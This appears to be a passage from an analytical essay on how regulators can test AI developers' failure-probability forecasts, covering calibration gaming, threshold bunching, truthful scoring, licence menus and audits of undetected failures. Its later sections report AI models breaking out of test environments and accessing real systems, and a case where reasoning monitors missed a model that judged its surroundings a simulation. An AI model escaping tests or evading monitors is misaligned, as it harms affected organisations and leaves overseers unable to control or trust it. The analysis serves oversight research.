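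Hart imagines a weather forecaster playing against a rainmaker, who decides each day whether it rains and can see all the past forecasts. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's method, including any dice the rainmaker rolls, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Over enough days, the frequencies would match the forecasts. So the forecaster has a good reply to every method the rainmaker might use. That doesn't usually mean that a single reply works against every method, but the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that one does in finite games where the players can randomize and one player's loss is the other's gain. The forecaster can therefore use a single randomized strategy that does well against any rainmaker, without knowing anything about the weather.

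The forecaster needs the randomness because the rainmaker could defeat any fixed rule by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. An attacker could make an AI developer's forecasts wrong in a similar way by reading the published probabilities and attacking the systems with the lowest ones.

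Hart also shows that the strategy needs about *N*³ forecasts to guarantee an average error of at most 1/*N*, so an error of 10 percentage points takes 1,000 forecasts and an error of 1 point takes a million. With 120 safety cases, the guarantee is only about 20 points, which is useless when failure rates are around 2%. No AI developer will game a calibration table this way soon. When failures are rare, an ignorant developer can do so more easily by stating the industry's average failure rate for every system.

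Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to a much larger class of tests. Their proof covers any test that rarely rejects the true probabilities, whatever those are, and that uses only the outcomes and forecasts up to the time of its verdict. Someone who knows only the test can pass it almost as often as someone who knows the true probabilities, however much data the tester collects. The betting test described earlier belongs to this class if the reviewer chooses the bets by a published rule. Its false alarm rate is at most 5%, so an ignorant developer could pass it with a probability of almost 95%.

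### What escapes the result

One way to stop developers from tailoring their estimates to the test is to keep it secret, since no single strategy can pass every such test. Choosing the test at random isn't enough if the developer knows each test's probability of being chosen.

The reviewer can also ask for more than one forecast at a time. If ten systems will come up for review one after another, the developer could state in advance what it would forecast for each one after every possible sequence of earlier outcomes, which takes 1,023 probabilities. This is easy in the example of the shared red-team exercise, because the 10% chance of a flaw and the two failure rates determine all of them. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test for such complete sets of forecasts that no random strategy can be sure of passing, because each strategy would fail on some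 sequences of outcomes. They don't claim that the test would probably catch an ignorant expert, and they stop short of recommending it.

Limiting the theories that experts may put forward can work too. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a test that ignorant experts can't beat if every theory has to treat the order of the outcomes as irrelevant. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) gives other conditions, but warns that a strategic expert may still pass the test on some sequences of outcomes. Some limits don't help, because the 2008 result by Olszewski and Sandroni still holds if, say, all probabilities have to lie between 0% and 10%. A very strict limit can make the expert unnecessary. If a reviewer already knows that all systems fail independently at one fixed rate, the record alone will eventually reveal that rate.

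Comparing rival forecasters seems more practical. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) studies tests that take two experts' forecasts and one record of outcomes, and either pick the better informed expert or reach no verdict. The tester doesn't need to know either expert's model beforehand. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, adds that such comparisons typically encourage experts to report their most accurate forecasts. This is a good reason to collect probabilities from both the developer and the reviewer, provided that each files them before seeing the other's. But if both know very little, the better informed one may still give poor estimates.

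A developer that passes a calibration test without understanding its systems could do less harm than the theorem might suggest. If the stated probabilities really match the frequencies in every group, a regulator who follows them does at least as well as one who treats all systems alike. But the regulator would be wrong to take the good record as proof that the developer understands its systems.

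### Numbers just below the threshold

A developer who knows the regulator's threshold can meet it without any of this mathematics by changing one estimate. In the coding assistant's safety case, 75% confidence in the red team gives a total risk of 2.25%, and the regulator restricts the assistant. Raising the confidence to 81% lowers the total to 1.95%, which is below the threshold, and no reviewer could prove that 81% was wrong.

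If many developers do this, their stated probabilities will bunch just below the 2% threshold. Suppose 40 safety cases state a probability within a quarter of a percentage point of the threshold. If honest estimates are spread smoothly, about 20 should fall on each side, and the chance that 30 or more fall below is about 0.1%. The reviewer can run this check on the day the safety cases arrive, whereas showing with 80% power that a stated 1.9% was really 2.2% would take outcomes from about 13,000 systems.

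Bunching can have innocent causes. People like round numbers, so the reviewer should exclude estimates of exactly 2%, or see whether similar spikes appear at 1% and 3%. Developers may also have made their systems safer to get under the threshold, which is what the regulator wants. If so, the safety case should describe what changed, such as a new filter or better monitoring. If only the developer's confidence in the red team has changed since the last draft, the developer should explain why.

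Small adjustments also do the regulator fairly little harm. When a system's true risk is 2.3%, the regulator loses 0.3 units more by leaving it unrestricted than by restricting it. If a developer states 1.9% when the true risk is 10%, the regulator loses 8 units per system, but those systems would fail often enough for a calibration check to catch the error much sooner. The regulator could make adjustments less attractive by adding intermediate options, such as extra monitoring, so that less depends on a single threshold. Keeping the exact threshold secret would also work, but companies could reasonably object that they can't comply with a rule they haven't seen.

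### Scores that reward honesty

Even a developer with no interest in the threshold may have a reason to lie, because ordinary calibration measures can reward lying. Suppose a developer has honestly given 200 systems a 1% probability of failure, and none has failed. This happens 13% of the time when the estimates are right, but the developer looks too cautious in the table because two failures were expected. The developer now believes that each of 20 new systems has a 10% chance of failing. If it gives them 1% as well, about two of them will fail, and the table's 1% row will show about 2 failures among 220 systems, which is close to 1%. The lie makes the developer look well calibrated, but it also adds about 160 units to the regulator's losses, because the regulator leaves 20 dangerous systems unrestricted.

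Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, ask whether a measure can avoid this and still protect people who act on the forecasts. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't do much better than by reporting them. Their first result is that a measure can't be truthful if it meets two conditions: it gives a small error to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coins, and a small error always guarantees that nobody loses much by acting on the forecasts. In some situations, such a measure gives an honest forecaster a large error and a dishonest one a small error.

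Their remedy starts from a measure they call the step calibration error. For each possible cutoff, the reviewer takes all the cases with a stated probability at or below it and finds the gap between predicted and actual failures. The error is the largest gap. In the first section's calibration table, the gap is 0 at a cutoff of 1%, 6 at 2% and 5%, and 1 at 10%, so the error is 6. The reviewer then repeats the calculation on randomly chosen subsets, in which each case has a 50% chance of appearing, and averages the results. A dishonest forecaster can still make predicted and actual failures match almost perfectly over the full record, but the random subsets reintroduce about as much chance error as an honest forecaster faces, so the forecaster gains little by lying.

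Qiao and Zhao prove that this version is approximately truthful if each outcome has its own fixed probability and the outcomes are independent. Without independence, they need the true probabilities to contain some random noise so that they don't cluster at particular values, which seems a mild requirement. The forecaster in their model cares only about the calibration score. This is a more serious limitation for AI regulation, because a developer who will lose a product launch by stating 2.1% has a stronger incentive to lie than any score can offset.

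### Making developers bet on their own compliance

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) addresses that incentive. The regulator charges developers a fee to enter the market and offers a menu of licenses, each of which pays an amount that depends on later test results. The menu is meant to keep out developers who break the rules, because they would expect to lose money on every license, while those who comply could expect a profit from at least one. Nobody has to state a probability, because the decision to enter reveals what the developer believes.

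For example, a license might pay 100 units if a system gets through its test period without failing, and nothing otherwise. If the fee is 98 units, a developer whose system has a 2% risk of failing expects to break even. At 1%, the developer expects to gain 1 unit, and at 5%, to lose 3.

Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists only if every random mixture of two sets of test results that violate the rule also violates it. (The set of violations also has to include its boundary.) Suppose a regulator requires that an assistant cause break-ins in fewer than 2% of tests and refuse fewer than 10% of legitimate requests. Model A causes no break-ins but refuses 18% of requests. Model B refuses nothing but causes break-ins in 3% of tests. Both violate the rule, but a service that sends half of its requests to each has rates of 1.5% and 9%, and complies. If both models lose money on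 every license, the mixture must lose money too, because its expected payment is the average of theirs. The regulator therefore has to admit at least one model that violates the rule or exclude a service that meets it. Checklists with several criteria typically have this problem. The regulator can treat the mixtures as violations too, but then some compliant developers will stay out.

The proposal assumes that developers know how their systems will perform, respond rationally to expected profit, and earn nothing outside the license. If a company expects to make billions from a product regardless of the license, a 98-unit fee won't deter it. The proposal also works badly for very rare failures. With a permitted risk of one in ten million and a license worth $1 billion, the fee would have to be $999,999,900. A perfectly safe developer would gain $100 and a developer with ten times the permitted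 risk would expect to lose $900, amounts too small to influence a decision about a billion-dollar product.

### Refused systems and changed systems

The first section assumed that a restriction prevents the harm but that someone still records the failure. If the regulator bans a system outright, there is no failure to record. Suppose developers estimate a 5% probability of failure for each of 500 systems when the true rate is 1%. The regulator bans them all and loses 1,000 units, when allowing them would have led to an expected loss of 500. No outcome will reveal this mistake, whereas estimates that are too low are exposed when the systems go on sale and fail. A regulator that learns only from visible errors will therefore tend to become more cautious, and the additional systems it bans will also leave no outcomes to record.

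Comparing the developer's estimates with the reviewer's also becomes harder. Suppose the developer states 1% for each of 100 systems and the reviewer states 7%. If the regulator follows the reviewer and restricts the systems, the restrictions cause a loss of 200 units. Leaving the systems alone would have caused a loss of about 100 units if the developer was right and 700 if the reviewer was, and the regulator can't find out which of them was right.

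Babichenko studies a decision-maker and an adviser, one of whom knows everything the other knows and more. Only the results of the decision-maker's choices are visible. If both recommend what they think best, the record can't show whether the adviser's choices would have turned out better. But if both know the scoring rule, care only about winning, and choose at the same time, a suitable rule will identify the better informed one in the long run. When the choice is between accepting and rejecting a risky project, this also works if the adviser goes first, but not if the decision-maker does. A regulator that wants to be judged against its reviewers should therefore have them file their advice before it announces a decision.

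However, a decision-maker who wants to win may choose badly on purpose. Babichenko proves that no scoring rule of this kind can both identify the better informed party and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions. Tossing a coin would achieve half. Real regulators have motives other than winning, so the loss would probably be smaller, but the result is a good argument against tying their pay or powers to such a score.

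Milder restrictions still produce outcomes to check, but they change the failure rate. Suppose a developer correctly gives a 5% probability of a break-in if its assistant goes on general sale, and the regulator limits sales to companies that have passed a security check. If 1% of systems restricted in this way have a break-in, the developer's estimate will look five times too high. To avoid this, the developer should file one probability for unrestricted use and another for each restriction the regulator might impose. Only the probability that matches the regulator's decision can be checked against what happens.

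The same thing happens when a company acts on a warning. After its models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic made the tests safer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, stronger isolation for high-risk tests, and practices for outside testers. If someone had predicted in June that there would be ten more incidents by December, few or no incidents that autumn would not have proved the forecast wrong, because it was about tests without these protections.

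### Failures nobody notices

Suppose developers give 1,000 systems a 1% probability of failure. The true rate is 2%, so 20 systems fail, but investigators detect only half of the failures. The record shows 10 failures, the number the developers predicted. If each failure causes an average of 100 units of harm, the regulator expects 1,000 units and bears 2,000.

More cases would make this worse, because with 100,000 systems the record would show about 1,000 failures and the 1% estimate would look very well supported. The betting test can't help either, since the recorded outcomes match the developers' estimates. The true rate is the recorded rate divided by the share of failures that investigators detect, and the calibration table doesn't contain that share.

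| Share detected | Failures recorded | Actual failures | Harm if unrestricted | Cost of restricting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 25% | 10 | 40 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

Anthropic's search for unauthorized access by its models shows how easily failures can go unnoticed. The company began looking on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents across six test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations affected, and neither had noticed anything. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

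The oldest incident, from January, was the last one staff found. The first scan missed it, and they discovered it only in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering material for METR.

According to Anthropic, the later search first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A standard method uses the overlap between two searches to estimate the total number of cases, including those both missed. If one search finds 10 failures and a second finds 8, including 4 of the first 10, the second search probably catches about 40% of all failures, so the total is about 20. Anthropic's earlier search found three incidents and the later one found those three and one more, which suggests a total of four. But the method assumes that the searches are independent, and Anthropic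 already knew what such incidents looked like when it ran the later one. Both searches could also have missed an incident without obvious signs of internet access.

Some failures are also harder to detect than others. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the incident that worried the company most, which involved Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. A detection rate measured on ordinary failures may therefore overstate how often the worst ones are detected.

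Counting recorded failures also penalizes developers that search hard for them. If a developer goes from detecting half of its failures to detecting all of them, its recorded failure rate doubles even though its systems are no more dangerous. The regulator should at least be more lenient about failures that the developer found and reported than about failures that an outsider uncovered.

### Recovering some of the outcomes

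Random audits are the most direct remedy for undetected failures. An auditor picks systems at random and searches their logs thoroughly, so the failure rate in the sample fairly estimates the rate among all systems in use. It takes roughly 900 such audits to tell a 2% failure rate from a stated 1% with 80% power. A cheaper option is to measure the detection rate by planting fake break-ins in the logs. If a developer's staff find 20 of 40 fakes, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 34% to 66%. A recorded failure rate of 1% then corresponds to a true rate of about 1.5% to 3%. This range still includes the 2% threshold, and it holds only if the fakes are as hard to find as real break-ins.

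Audits of single transcripts are much less useful for very rare incidents. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first pass didn't flag, and finds nothing. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 470,000, could still contain an incident. To rule out more than 100 incidents, the auditor would have to read about 14 million transcripts and find nothing.

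Auditors also need to see the logs. METR's agreement to investigate the four incidents initially ran for eight weeks. According to Anthropic, it covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by mid-October, Anthropic was giving METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees have for safety reviews. That should help a good deal, though a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily.

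Governments can also require companies to report incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that Europe already requires reports of serious incidents and that OpenAI has asked Congress to make notification compulsory. Such a duty stops companies from hiding failures they know about, but it doesn't address failures they haven't found and might discourage them from looking. Companies therefore also need a duty to search for failures, with a minimum standard of thoroughness.

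The regulator can run limited trials of refused systems. For example, it could leave a random selection of systems unrestricted when their stated probability is 2.5%, just above the threshold. If the 2.5% is right, each trial adds half a unit of loss on average. Showing with 80% power that the true rate is only 1% would take about 530 trials, with an expected extra loss of 265 units if the developers were right. If the true rate is 1%, the regulator would save an average of 1 unit on every later system of this kind. Each trial of a system with a 10% risk would add an average of 8 units of loss, so trials make sense mainly near the threshold.

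Trials would also make it possible to compare the developer with the reviewer. In each pivotal case, the regulator could toss a coin to decide whether to restrict the system. A restriction always costs 2 units, so the regulator only needs outcomes for the unrestricted half. If 3 of 50 unrestricted systems fail, following the reviewer would have saved 300 − 100 = 200 units on those systems, and about 400 on all 100. However, the regulator would be exposing the public to systems that one party considers too dangerous. That might be acceptable for a break-in, with willing customers and insurance, but nobody should run such a trial on a system that might cause a catastrophe.

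If some systems' outcomes stay missing, the regulator can still calculate limits on the failure rate by assuming first that none of those systems failed and then that all of them did. Suppose 8 out of 1,000 unrestricted systems are known to have failed, and the developers have lost the logs for another 10. The failure rate is between 0.8% and 1.8%, so it is below the threshold either way. With 20 missing logs, the upper limit would be 2.8%, and the rate could be on either side of the threshold. For refused systems, the limits are usually too wide to be useful. If 400 out of 500 systems never went on sale and 3 of the other 100 failed, the rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 0.6% to 80.6%. A regulator could narrow that range by assuming, for example, that the refused systems were at least as risky as the accepted ones, but there would be no outcomes to confirm the assumption.

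None of these remedies works for a failure so severe that nobody survives to record it. If an AI system had a 10% chance each year of causing human extinction, anyone who checked after ten years would find that no extinction had occurred, just as they would if the chance were one in ten million. A developer who had understated the risk would never have a failure counted against it. Fines and forfeited fees would not deter the developer either, because nobody would be left to collect them.
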